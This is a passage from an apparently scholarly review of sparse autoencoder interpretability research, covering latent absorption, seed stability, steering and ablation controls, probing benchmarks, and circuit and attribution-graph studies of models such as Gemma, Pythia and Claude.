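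But the latents were worse classifiers than the probes, because a more specific latent sometimes activated in place of the expected one. One latent in layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B seemed to represent "starts with S", yet it did not activate on the word "short". Another latent, which responds to forms of "short", activated instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as similar to the probe as the main latent's, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the residual stream. Ablating it had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter of "short". The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part of its direction that lay along the probe before ablating it.

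They call this absorption. Every occurrence of "short" starts with S, so the specific latent can represent the starting letter as well as the word, and the general latent can stay inactive. In a toy example with four features, absorption appeared only when one feature never occurred without another, as in the artificial data of Bussmann and colleagues. The study found absorption in all of the several hundred language-model dictionaries it tested, so training with more seeds is unlikely to reveal the gaps in general latents as disagreements between dictionaries.

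Splitting and absorption affect localization differently. A researcher can still recombine the three base64 latents that result from a split. With absorption, the latent for words that start with S has exceptions that don't appear in the examples that activate it most strongly, so ablating it to remove the network's information about the letter will leave some of that information in place. Ablating a latent for deception could be incomplete for the same reason.

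Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for such exceptions without deciding in advance what a latent means. For each latent, they collected 15 texts that activate it, had a language model write ten new texts of the same kind, and counted how many of the new texts activated it. Most latents did well, but in a Gemma Scope dictionary of about a million latents, 82 of 1,347 with very good description scores responded to half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 of those responded to a fifth or fewer.

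A possible explanation is that the language model wrote poor examples. To check this, Tian and colleagues showed people texts that had failed to activate a latent, mixed with real examples and unrelated texts. The judges called 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the latent's known examples, and said the same of 83% of the real examples. The test doesn't show whether the latent misses cases of its concept or tracks something narrower that the judges did not notice, but in both cases the description is wrong about what the latent does.

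About 6% of well-described latents is a small share, but the true share may be higher because Tian and colleagues excluded latents that were too rare to give 15 examples or that often failed to respond to shortened versions of their own examples. These exclusions removed 79% of latents in the million-latent dictionaries. Larger dictionaries capture what smaller ones miss, as stitching showed, but average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew in all seven designs tested, so their individual latents are less reliable.

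### Subspaces that recur

In the largest study of seeds, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2. Their results suggest that unmatched latents may have more in common than they seem to. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. These unstable latents were rarer and more often responded to spelling. Automatic descriptions used the word "substring" for 39% of them, compared with 11% of the stable ones. They also mattered less to the reconstruction, which barely changed even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones to allow for their rarity.

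The individual unstable latents did not recur across runs, but those from different runs seem to lie in the same subspace of activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues found the main dimensions along which one run's unstable latents varied, and these dimensions described other runs' unstable latents almost as well.

They reproduced this in artificial data with 32 dimensions, in which 80 features pointed in general directions and another 20 lay in one plane. Nearly every run recovered the 80. Latents for the other 20 had only about a 25% chance of reappearing, because several sets of directions can represent that many features in one plane about equally well. Real networks may contain such planes. Leask and colleagues mention a cluster of GPT-2 latents that represent the days of the week as a cycle. If a network represents weekdays as positions on a circle, the natural part is the plane that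 contains the circle, and a latent for Tuesday corresponds to one point on the circle.

But the subspace in GPT-2 is far larger than a plane. The unstable latents use about 60% of the layer's 768 dimensions, or more than 450, by a measure called effective rank. A subspace that large can't be assigned a single task. It may consist of many small subspaces, each with its own task, but Gerasimov and colleagues did not separate them, and they say they have not shown that all unstable latents arise in this way.

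Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether matched latents have the same effect. Li used two image encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, which turn a picture into one vector for each small patch. In each of three settings, Li ablated a latent, recorded the change in the encoder's output, then did the same with the latent's match from another seed. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first. In the three settings, 12%, 41% and 70% of pairs passed. When the second dictionary had random directions, none of the 3,200 pairs passed in any setting.

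A formula from the same study explains why similar directions are not enough. Let *c* be the cosine similarity of the two directions, *ρ* the similarity of the latents' activity across patches, and *r* the ratio of their overall strengths. The squared difference between what the two latents add to the layer, relative to the first latent's contribution, is

1 + *r*² − 2*rcρ*

The pass mark corresponds to 0.25. If *r* is 1 and both similarities are 0.9, the result is 0.38, so the pair's contributions differ too much to pass. Even if the two latents are always active together and their strengths have the most favourable ratio, the result is 1 − *c*², which is 0.51 at the usual threshold of 0.7. In that best case, *c* must be at least 0.87 for the pair to pass. Many of the pairs that other studies count as matches therefore make noticeably different contributions to the layer.

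Li also tried to imitate each latent with a weighted combination of all the latents in the other dictionary. This should work well if the dictionaries differ only in their choice of axes for a common subspace. But in each setting, between 544 and 2,048 of the 2,560 pairs were not close matches, and the method succeeded for at most 11 of these. This is probably because a latent has both a direction and a pattern of activity across inputs, and a fixed combination of latents with different patterns can't reproduce that activity. A subspace can recur even when nothing in one dictionary reproduces a given latent in another. Li studied image encoders and trained the dictionaries on only 4,000 pictures, so the result may not hold for GPT-2.

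### Stable effects from unstable directions

Another possibility is that the directions vary but their effects do not. In *PHYSSAE*, Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) studied physics-informed networks, which learn to solve an equation such as the one for the spread of heat. The network takes a position and a time and returns a value such as the temperature. Dictionaries trained from different seeds had very few directions in common. Matched latents had an average similarity of 0.33 to 0.37, and only 1 to 2% exceeded 0.7.

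For each physical quantity, such as how steeply the temperature changes, Patil and colleagues ablated the latent that tracked it best. They measured the smallest fraction of space and time that contained 80% of the resulting change in output. For the heat equation, this fraction was 17%, compared with 70% for a principal component. They report that this localization was stable although the latents were not, and conclude that it is a property of the network, not of a particular dictionary.

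The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The paper measures stability across networks trained from different seeds, not across dictionaries trained on one network. The text gives a standard deviation below 0.05 for four of the six equations, but the main results list values from 0.11 to 0.33, which may include differences between physical quantities. The paper also compares the effect of ablating each chosen latent with that of ablating control latents with similar average activity. It defines a negative score to mean that the chosen latent had the more concentrated effect, but the score is positive for four of the six equations.

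The localization also has a simpler explanation. The layer studied feeds directly into the output through a weighted sum, so the effect of ablating a latent is its activity multiplied by a constant, at least when the network has a single output. The map of the effect then matches the map of the latent's activity. Any dictionary whose latents are mostly inactive will give concentrated effects, whatever its directions are.

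The disagreement between these dictionaries is also unsurprising. The layer has 128 dimensions, so by the condition in the theorem that Song and colleagues use, codes stop being unique above 64 active latents. These dictionaries had between 77 and 141 active on average. Li's results follow a similar pattern. The share of pairs that passed was lowest (12%) where 552 latents were active at once and highest (70%) where 76 were. Low agreement may often mean that a dictionary isn't sparse enough, in which case the disagreement is weak evidence about whether the network has parts.

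### Artifacts, subspaces or many decompositions

Latents in general can't be dismissed as artifacts of the dictionary, because about half of those in GPT-2 reappear in almost every run, and the stable ones account for most of what the dictionary reconstructs. A latent is more likely to be an artifact if it appears in only one run and removing it makes little difference. Even then, the experiments with spare latents show that an unmatched latent can be a fair approximation of a real feature. Latents that recur can still reflect absorption, an artifact of the method that can affect every run.

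Treating subspaces as the real units would be an ordinary revision of what counts as a part, like the biochemists' move from zymase to phosphate compounds. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) advises researchers to treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis and revise it based on what stays the same across seeds, and cites the recurring subspaces as an example. But a subspace has to meet the same standards as any other part. Researchers would have to find small ones, show what each does, and show that arbitrary subspaces of the same size don't do it equally well.

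Williams and colleagues argue that feature splitting is an anomaly only for people who assume that a network must have one true decomposition, which they doubt. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which are the real parts, because mechanisms contain smaller mechanisms and different questions call for different levels. Paulo and Belrose reach a similar view from their experiments, and describe a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition". Leask and colleagues advise choosing a dictionary's size to suit the task.

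This is a good reply to the objection about splitting. One latent is enough to tell whether a network recognizes base64, but explaining how it predicts the next character may take three. The two descriptions are compatible, and we can say how they are related. This is also a good reply to the complaint that the Einstein latent has components.

Pluralism doesn't work nearly as well for differences between seeds. Two dictionaries that differ only in their seed have the same size and describe the same layer for the same purpose, so they can't differ because of the level they describe or the question they address. Suppose two researchers use them to explain one behavior and name different latents. If their explanations predict the same result for every intervention, the content of both is whatever they have in common, and the individual latents are only labels for it, so a pluralist has conceded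 the relabelling charge for those latents. If the predictions differ, at least one explanation is wrong, and an experiment can show which, so there aren't two correct explanations for a pluralist to accept.

Williams and colleagues still want a decomposition to be useful for explanation and intervention, so a researcher who shares their view can't defend a latent just by saying that other decompositions are possible. Song and colleagues point out that even a decomposition meant only to be useful is more useful if its components are stable. A pluralist who relies on a latent should therefore be able to say how changing it affects the network's behavior, and should expect someone with another dictionary to be able to confirm that effect.

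## Whether the network uses the directions that are found

Two dictionaries may agree on a latent because both have picked up the same pattern in the activations, whether or not later layers respond to it. To find out whether the network uses a direction, researchers have to intervene on it. Hu and colleagues warn that the results of such experiments are easy to overread, because people run together claims that need different evidence. For a direction that supposedly concerns coffee, there are three:

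1. Information: activity along the direction indicates whether the text is about coffee.
2. Influence: changing this activity changes what the network writes.
3. Role: the direction does a particular job, such as telling later layers that the topic is coffee.

The first claim can be true without the second. As Hu and colleagues point out, neuroscientists can read the category of a seen object from activity in much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people will categorize the object. The second claim can also be true without the third, because a component can affect the output in many ways.

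### Steering, ablation and patching

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) adopt a two-part test for whether part of a network represents a concept. The part must become active when the concept occurs in the input, and changing the part must change how the concept affects the network's prediction. This is close to Craver's mutual manipulability test. The later version of Craver's test has three experiments, which for a latent correspond to recording its activity, ablating it and steering with it.

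Steering shows that later layers respond to a direction. It doesn't show that they normally receive that signal, especially if the push is far larger than any the network produces itself. Ablation is better evidence about normal operation because it removes activity that was already there. But a large effect may only reflect the disturbance, and a small one may mean that another part of the network compensated. Hu and colleagues describe the first problem in zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts the bird's song, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing disturbed circuits further along, so it exaggerated what the region itself contributes. The second problem occurs in neural networks. When researchers ablate attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, later components partly compensate, by an amount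 that varies from input to input.

In activation patching, researchers run the network on two inputs and copy some activity from one run into the other, as Cunningham and colleagues did with the names Bob and Vanessa. The copied strengths come from a real input, so each latent stays within its normal range, although the network might never produce that combination of activity by itself. Patching shows that a difference between the two inputs reaches the output through the copied activity. The result depends on which inputs researchers compare and how they measure the change in the output.

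None of these experiments is enough on its own to show what role a latent plays. Hu and colleagues recommend stating what a component is thought to do, then predicting which later quantities an intervention will change and which it will leave unchanged. If two accounts of a latent predict the same effects, researchers need another experiment to distinguish them.

### Choosing a control

Almost any direction has some influence, because it overlaps at least slightly with the weights of later neurons. In Gemma 2 2B, the typical overlap for a random direction is about 1/48, so a push along it has to be about 48 times as long to affect a given neuron as much as a push along that neuron's own weights. But steering often uses long pushes, and there are thousands of later neurons to disturb, so a random direction is a useful control only if the push along it is as long as the push along the feature's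 direction.

A random direction can be too weak a control, because activations vary much more along some directions than others, and a latent usually points where they vary a lot. For some of their random dictionaries, Korznikov and colleagues therefore drew directions from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations. Another good control is a different latent from the same dictionary. If this second latent changes the output just as much but in a different and predictable way, the first latent's effect is specific to that latent.

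Researchers also compare latents with directions made from labelled examples. The simplest is the difference of means, the average activation vector on texts that contain a concept minus the average on texts that don't. This comparison answers a different question from the random control. Since every activation vector is its reconstruction plus an error ε, the difference of means is

Σ (*z̄*ᵢ⁺ − *z̄*ᵢ⁻)*d*ᵢ + (ε̄⁺ − ε̄⁻)

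where the bars are averages and the signs mark texts with and without the concept. So it contains every latent that tends to accompany the concept, in roughly its normal proportion, along with whatever the dictionary has missed. If several latents carry a concept together, the difference of means should steer better than any one of them, even if each latent is a genuine part. Losing to it is evidence against the claim that a single latent carries the whole concept, which is a claim of direct localization, but not against latents as parts.

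A supervised probe is a good measure of how much information a layer contains but can be a poor guide to influence. Suppose a concept adds its strength *a* to the first of two numbers, and unrelated activity adds *n* to both, so the activation vector is (*a* + *n*, *n*). Subtracting the second number from the first gives *a* exactly, so (1, −1) is a perfect probe. But steering along (1, −1) adds two units of the concept and removes one unit of the unrelated activity. The difference between the mean activations with and without the concept would point along (1, 0), and steering along that direction changes only the concept.

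### Tests of information

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether latents make better probes. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. They used Gemma 2 9B with the Gemma Scope dictionaries, and repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B. For each task, they picked the latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128 of them, and trained a classifier on those. They compared this classifier with five standard kinds of classifier trained directly on the activations.

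They asked whether someone who already had the five standard methods would gain anything by adding the latent-based probe. For each task, this person tries every method on validation data and keeps the best one. With plenty of balanced data, the latent-based probe was the best choice on 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding it slightly lowered average performance on the test data. It also didn't help when there were as few as two training examples or when one class was rare. In separate head-to-head comparisons, ordinary logistic regression did better than the latent-based probe when some of the training labels were wrong, and usually when the test data differed in kind from the training data.

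In one of these failures, a latent described as "mentions of living rooms" identified English sentences containing "living room" almost perfectly, with a score of 0.99. (The score is the chance that a random positive example ranks above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the score fell to 0.64, because the latent did not respond to the French phrase at all. It carries information about an English expression, whereas the Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude responded to the bridge in several languages.

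Another latent responded to ungrammatical sentences, but its activations often didn't match the labels in a well-known dataset of grammatical judgments. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models label 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority label differed from the original for 25% of them. On sentences with wrong labels, the latent was considerably more accurate than a probe trained on the original labels. The labels had not shaped the latent's direction, so their errors had not affected it. This is good evidence that the dictionary captured something close to grammaticality in the activations, but not that Gemma uses it.

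In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar results on a task closer to practical safety work: detecting whether a user wants help with something harmful. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on different datasets with unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. A linear probe on the activations scored above 0.999 even on the unfamiliar data. No single latent could fit the training data. Probes with about twenty latents could, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the dictionary further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

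The team had expected the opposite, since they thought a probe restricted to a few meaningful latents would have less chance to learn accidental patterns. Because of this result and failures on other tasks, they lowered the priority of research on sparse autoencoders but kept the method as a tool.

The interpretability researcher Sam Marks replied that such experiments don't test whether a dictionary decomposes activations well. Even with a perfect decomposition, he argued, probes on a few latents might not generalize much better than ordinary probes. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that a linear probe is trained to detect the benchmark's concept of harm, while the network may use a slightly different one. A latent that matched the network's concept would then score worse than the probe because of that difference. The participant suggested predicting the network's behavior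 instead, such as whether it will refuse a request.

Both replies seem right about localization. A probe can combine all the activations in whatever way best predicts the label, so its advantage doesn't show how the network divides up its work. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even the network's true representations might offer only a slight advantage for probing. But the results do rule out the idea that every concept that matters to people has its own latent, which researchers only need to find. Either the network has no single part for harmful intent, or it has one that these dictionaries don't capture.

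### Tests of influence

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting concepts and steering with them. It used 500 concepts at each of four layers in the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The concepts came from published descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so each one already had a latent that was supposed to represent it. A language model wrote texts containing each concept, and the supervised methods learned from 144 labelled examples per concept.

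For steering, Gemma answered ordinary instructions while the researchers pushed its activations along the chosen direction. GPT-4o-mini, another language model, wrote the prompts for the prompting method, and a language-model judge gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean

3 / (1/*c* + 1/*i* + 1/*f*)

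which is zero if any of the three is zero. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, for example. The researchers tried 14 strengths for each concept, chose the best on half the instructions and tested it on the other half.

| Method | Detection (0.5 is guessing) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (training small additions to the weights) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained to detect and steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
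| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| First principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

The lowest possible score above zero is 1, so an average of 0.165 means that at most about one answer in six included the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. That is a poor result for controlling a model, but for localization the differences between detection and steering scores matter more. The linear probe was among the best methods at detection but among the worst at steering, as in the example with two numbers. Choosing the latent with labelled examples didn't improve steering, but it raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, so much of the failure at detection came from bad descriptions.

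The detection results also show that information about a concept is easy to obtain, since counting the words in a text, without looking at the network, did about as well as the best-matching latent. Latents steered the network less well than the difference of means, but better than principal components and linear probes. The main results include no random directions for comparison, so they don't show how much of the latents' small effect is specific to the latents.

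Wu and colleagues accept that their results partly reflect poor descriptions of the latents. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tried to improve the descriptions using posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag questions with topics such as "baseball". They looked for latents that were often active on posts with a given tag and rarely on others, discarded those that seemed unlikely to affect the output, and kept the 50 best matches for each forum. They then tested these on the AxBench steering task with Gemma 2 9B. For several forums, steering was about as good as the LoRA result from AxBench. Prompting was still better.

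The LoRA figures come from other concepts and two different layers, so the comparison isn't direct. Prompting also improved with the new labels, which suggests that forum tags are easier to work with than the original descriptions. To address this, Jørgensen and Hansen look only at whether the answers included the concept. On that measure, the gap between latents and prompting had mostly closed.

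The study's most relevant finding for localization is that latents chosen only for when they are active still steered the model towards the right topic. Filtering out those with little expected influence hardly changed the results. Bricken and colleagues wanted a decomposition in which a latent's activity and its effects match, and for these latents they do. But the 50 matches were highly selected from a dictionary of about 131,000 latents, so they give no reason to expect the same of a typical latent. The study also doesn't show whether the latents are parts, because steering with a mixture of several parts could produce the same text.

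Korznikov and colleagues also used random dictionaries as a control for a more precise intervention, editing one fact without changing others. For a city such as Paris, their test copies the strengths of some latents from a run on Tokyo, then checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The score is the average of two success rates, one for changing the intended fact and one for preserving the rest. One version kept the encoder fixed at random values, so that chance largely determined what activated each latent. This version scored 0.63, about the same as the one with fixed random directions (up to 0.62) and below an ordinary dictionary (0.72 to 0.74).

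Korznikov and colleagues find these scores surprisingly good. But by their definition, an edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would fail completely at the first task and succeed completely at the second. An ordinary dictionary scores 0.22 to 0.24 above that baseline and the two random ones at most 0.13 above it, so the learned directions roughly double the benefit. The random dictionaries have some success, probably because the experimenters train a filter that selects which latents to copy. With more than 70,000 directions available, the filter can assemble a useful combination even if none of the directions means anything. A successful edit may therefore reflect the choice of combination as much as the latents themselves.

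### The coffee latent and the coffin

Ronge and colleagues looked more closely at individual latents, using public dictionaries for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. One latent in layer 18 behaved much as we would expect from Anthropic's earlier work. It was active on words about coffee in English, German and Japanese. Steering with it changed the continuation of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee, and steering against it removed coffee from a sentence about Swedish breakfasts.

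A latent in layer 29, near the end of the network, had the description "references to coffee". It was active on "coffee shop" but also on "coffin", because it responded to the token "coff". Ronge and colleagues gave the model an unfinished sentence about a funeral, ending in "lowered the". Normally the model continued with "coffin". When they steered strongly against the latent, the model used related words such as "casket" instead.

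This experiment separates different accounts of the latent's role, as Hu and colleagues ask. If the latent represented coffee as a topic, suppressing it should not have affected text about a funeral. If it represented coffins, "casket" should have become less likely too. The result fits a third account, that the latent helps the network write words beginning with "coff". This role would make sense so close to the output, where the network selects a token.

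Ronge and colleagues found the same pattern in a latent described as concerning Morocco, which responded to "mor" in words such as "morsel". They conclude that such cases undermine the claim that sparse autoencoders extract human concepts. The coffin result still supports localization, because the latent's activity and effect agree and together suggest a narrower and more definite task than its label did. Mutual manipulability can't reveal that a label is wrong if researchers specify the wrong behavior. Someone who had tested the latent only on sentences about coffee would have confirmed the wrong account.

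The evidence for the narrower account is still thin. A latent's strength is never negative in normal operation, but steering strongly against it pushes the activations past zero in the opposite direction. Ordinary ablation, which sets the strength to zero, would be a fairer test of what the latent contributes. Ronge and colleagues present their cases only as examples, which don't show how common such latents are.

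Other latents had no clear role. One described as being about drinks, particularly wine and coffee, was inactive on the word "coffee" alone but active after "cup of", even in "cup of poison". Another, described as being about climate change, was active on more than 96% of all tokens. Steering also had unpredictable effects at different strengths. Steering with a tennis latent first changed the model's stated favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and produced tennis only at twice that strength. If the latent normally signalled tennis, we would expect weak steering to make tennis slightly more likely. That may have happened without changing the words the model wrote, so word probabilities would be a better measure than the finished text.

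### What the reconstruction leaves out

Replacing a layer's activation vectors with their reconstructions tests the whole dictionary at once, whereas the evidence so far concerns one or a few latents at a time. If the latents included everything the network uses, its predictions should barely change, but they became much worse in both Cunningham and colleagues' small model and GPT-4.

The size of the reconstruction error predicts this damage poorly. In the earlier example with three neurons, the next layer adds their outputs with weights 1, 2 and 2. All errors of length 1 count equally in the autoencoder's loss, but one along (1, 2, 2) changes the result by 3, while one that only raises the second neuron's output and lowers the third's by the same amount doesn't change it.

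Whether the information in a reconstruction is usable also depends on what reads it. Suppose that an autoencoder halves activity along one direction. A newly trained probe can double its weights and recover the information perfectly, but the network's weights are fixed, so later layers receive half the signal they were trained on. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes autoencoders designed to preserve what linear readouts can extract, and states explicitly that its guarantee applies only to readouts fitted again to the reconstruction. The guarantee doesn't imply that the network's frozen weights can use the result.

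So some of the damage comes from distortion, as with shrinkage, and some from missing information. Smith and colleagues measured the effect of the missing information by training probes for harmful intent on reconstructions instead of the original activations. On prompts similar to the training data, the score fell by only 0.002. On unfamiliar prompts, it fell by 0.048 with the original Gemma Scope dictionary and by 0.039 with a version trained further on conversations. The reconstruction error therefore contains information about harmful intent that matters more on unfamiliar prompts than on familiar ones, where other cues probably suffice.

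Missing latents account for part of the error, since Leask and colleagues could reduce it by adding latents from a larger dictionary. In Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, where some features were much rarer than others, the dictionaries captured mostly the common ones and left the rare ones largely in the error. Error can also remain because an autoencoder has fitted the data with the wrong directions. When all 3,200 features were equally common, a BatchTopK autoencoder explained about two thirds of the variance but closely matched only three features, while a TopK autoencoder recovered nearly all of them. Adding more latents of the same kind to the BatchTopK autoencoder might not have helped.

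The error also affects experiments on single latents. When Templeton and colleagues clamped a latent, they left the error in place, which kept the rest of the computation close to normal. Ablations usually leave it in place too. If the dictionary has captured only some of the network's activity for a concept, the rest remains in the error and can still influence the output. An ablation may therefore have little effect because the dictionary is incomplete, even if the network uses the concept.

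### What laboratories use latents for

Smith and colleagues found their dictionaries most helpful for checking data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, and it worked because only the harmless set contained questions. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a collection of texts by people and by ChatGPT. A latent for punctuation separated the two groups because ChatGPT's texts were more likely to end in a full stop.

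These uses depend on the latents' descriptions but not on whether the latents are parts of the network. A latent can reveal a flaw in a dataset by being active on the wrong examples, even if the network doesn't use it. Kantamneni and colleagues were also able to find the punctuation problem without a dictionary, by applying an ordinary probe to 2.8 million tokens of other text and looking at where it was most active. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they say they regularly saw promising results for latents disappear once they worked harder on the alternative.

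By 2025, the researchers on both sides of the DeepMind discussion mostly valued sparse autoencoders as a way to generate hypotheses. One participant compared them to clustering algorithms, which sort data into useful groups without revealing the "true representational directions" of a model. In 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen took a similar view of steering, calling it controlled damage to the model and therefore better suited to checking what a latent does than to use in products.

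Marks is more interested in a use that does depend on influence. He and his colleagues had a classifier that relied on people's gender when it should not have. They looked through the latents that contributed to its decisions and removed the ones that seemed to concern gender. Unlike most other methods, this didn't require any examples labelled by gender. It works only if the chosen latents carry the information that the classifier uses and removing them leaves the rest of its knowledge intact. But deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well on this task too. Marks accepts that the task is therefore easier than he had thought, and he is less confident that the method would work on a harder one. A better test would use a concept that can't be removed by deleting particular words.

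## Whether the directions combine into a mechanism

To explain a mechanism, we need to know both its parts and how they work together. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that separate findings about a network don't add up to an account of its functional organization, which we need to predict how it will behave in new situations. Their example is CLIP, an image model that classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Knowing that the label influenced the result did not explain why CLIP classified the image by the label instead of the apple. Researchers could explain the mistake once they found neurons in CLIP that respond to both images and text.

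Kästner and Crook allow a mechanism's components to be distributed, so latents could qualify as components. But an account of functional organization also has to show which latents affect which others, and the Bryant experiment on Claude 3 Sonnet did not show this.

### Circuits of latents

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries for Pythia-70M's residual stream at every layer and for the outputs of its attention and MLP sublayers. They treated both the latents and the reconstruction errors as nodes in the network's computation.

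Their test case was subject-verb agreement. They used pairs of inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and measured the network's preference *m* for "are" over "is" (the difference between the log probabilities). They built a circuit in four steps:

1. Run the network on both inputs and record each node's value, *a* on the first and *a*′ on the second.
2. Estimate how much *m* would change on the first input if the node had the value *a*′. Measuring this exactly would take a separate run for every node, so they multiplied *a*′ − *a* by the rate at which *m* changes with the node, averaged over ten points between the two values.
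3. Keep the nodes whose estimated effect exceeds a threshold.
4. Estimate the effects of the connections between nodes in a similar way, and keep those above a second threshold.

To test a circuit *C*, they set every node outside it to its average value and measured how much of the preference remained:

faithfulness = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*M*) − *m*(∅))

Here *M* is the whole network and ∅ is the network with every node set to its average. For example, if *m* is 4.5 for the whole network, 0.5 with every node averaged, and 3.5 for the circuit, the faithfulness is 0.75.

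Circuits with fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the behavior, whereas about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half. Ablating a few nodes from a circuit also destroyed the network's performance, while hundreds of neurons had to be ablated for the same effect. But each error counts as one node even though it is an entire vector, so the comparison favours the latents. The errors contained only 1 to 15% of the variance in the activations, yet removing those in the residual stream severely disrupted the network.

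One circuit concerns sentences that begin like "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb has to agree with "athlete", not "managers". It has two pathways. In one, latents detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. The other uses latents that detect phrase and clause boundaries to carry this information to the end of the clause. This division into subtasks is sensible, but Marks and colleagues set a high threshold to keep the circuit small enough to label by hand, and its 86 nodes have a faithfulness of only 0.21, which means the labeled circuit covers about a fifth of the behavior.

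### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues built their graphs from transcoders instead of autoencoders, because a transcoder's latents stand in for a step of computation. Each latent in their cross-layer transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer and helps reconstruct the output of the neurons in that layer and all later ones. Replacing the neurons with these latents gives what they call a replacement model.

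To study one prompt, they make the replacement model match the original exactly. They add the reconstruction errors back and freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token takes from earlier ones, along with the factors that rescale activations. The effect of one latent on another is then linear, and the connection from a source *s* to a target *t* has the strength

*A*(*s* → *t*) = *a*ₛ × *w*(*s* → *t*)

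where *a*ₛ is the source's strength and *w* is how much each unit of it adds to the target's total. If *a*ₛ is 3 and *w* is 0.5, the source contributes 1.5. A target's total is the sum of its incoming connections. Ameisen and colleagues call the resulting network of latents, tokens, errors and outputs an attribution graph. They prune away the nodes and connections that contribute least to the output.

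"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36+59=". Latents first represent each number, its last digit and its approximate size. Along one pathway, the latents for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a latent for that pair of digits, which activates latents for sums that end in 5. Other pathways use the approximate sizes to estimate the sum, for instance as about 92. Later latents combine the two results to produce 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

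The latent for the pair of digits may look like a detour, but some step of this kind is necessary. A latent's total is a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers, so if *T*(*a*, *b*) is its total for *a* + *b*, then

*T*(1, 4) + *T*(2, 3) = *T*(1, 3) + *T*(2, 4)

A latent for sums equal to 5 would need a positive total for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 add up to the same amount as those two, so at least one of them would also be positive, and the latent would respond to that pair too. No latent can therefore recognize a sum in one step from the two numbers alone. Ameisen and colleagues at first thought the latent for 6 and 9 represented sums ending in 5, because they had only looked at texts that activated it. They corrected this once they could see its response to every pair of numbers.

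The researchers tested the graph by reversing the sign of each group of latents. Disrupting a last-digit group suppressed the rest of its pathway but left the estimate of the sum mostly intact, and disrupting the approximate-size group did the opposite. This is a double dissociation, and it is better evidence than neuropsychologists usually have because the researchers also observed the intermediate steps. When they suppressed "ends in 6", Claude answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 for the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but it gave 91. Another limitation is that reversing a latent's sign takes it outside its normal range.

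### How much the graphs capture

When Ameisen and colleagues ran the replacement model without restoring the errors, its most likely next token matched the original model's on half of their test prompts. They used an 18-layer model and a transcoder with 10 million latents. They excluded prompts that the original model got wrong and easy ones, where it was more than 80% confident.

Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on errors. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' input that does not come from errors, with more weight on important nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that we can trace back to the prompt. For one example prompt, the scores were 0.80 and 0.61, so 39% of the influence started in errors, which the graph does not explain. The replacement score is lower because the share lost to errors grows with each step. If a fifth of every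 node's input came from errors, only 64% of the influence would remain after two steps.

Transcoders trained separately on each layer had nearly the same completeness on this prompt, 0.78, but a replacement score of only 0.37. The cross-layer design may therefore do better mainly because its paths are shorter. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with per-layer ones. Shorter paths are an advantage only if the missing steps were redundant, and training favors cross-layer transcoders that replace real chains of steps with shortcuts.

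Pruning makes a graph easier to read but less complete. A graph for one acronym had a completeness score of 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27. In a graph for a malware request disguised with odd spelling and capitals, nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had led Claude to refuse.

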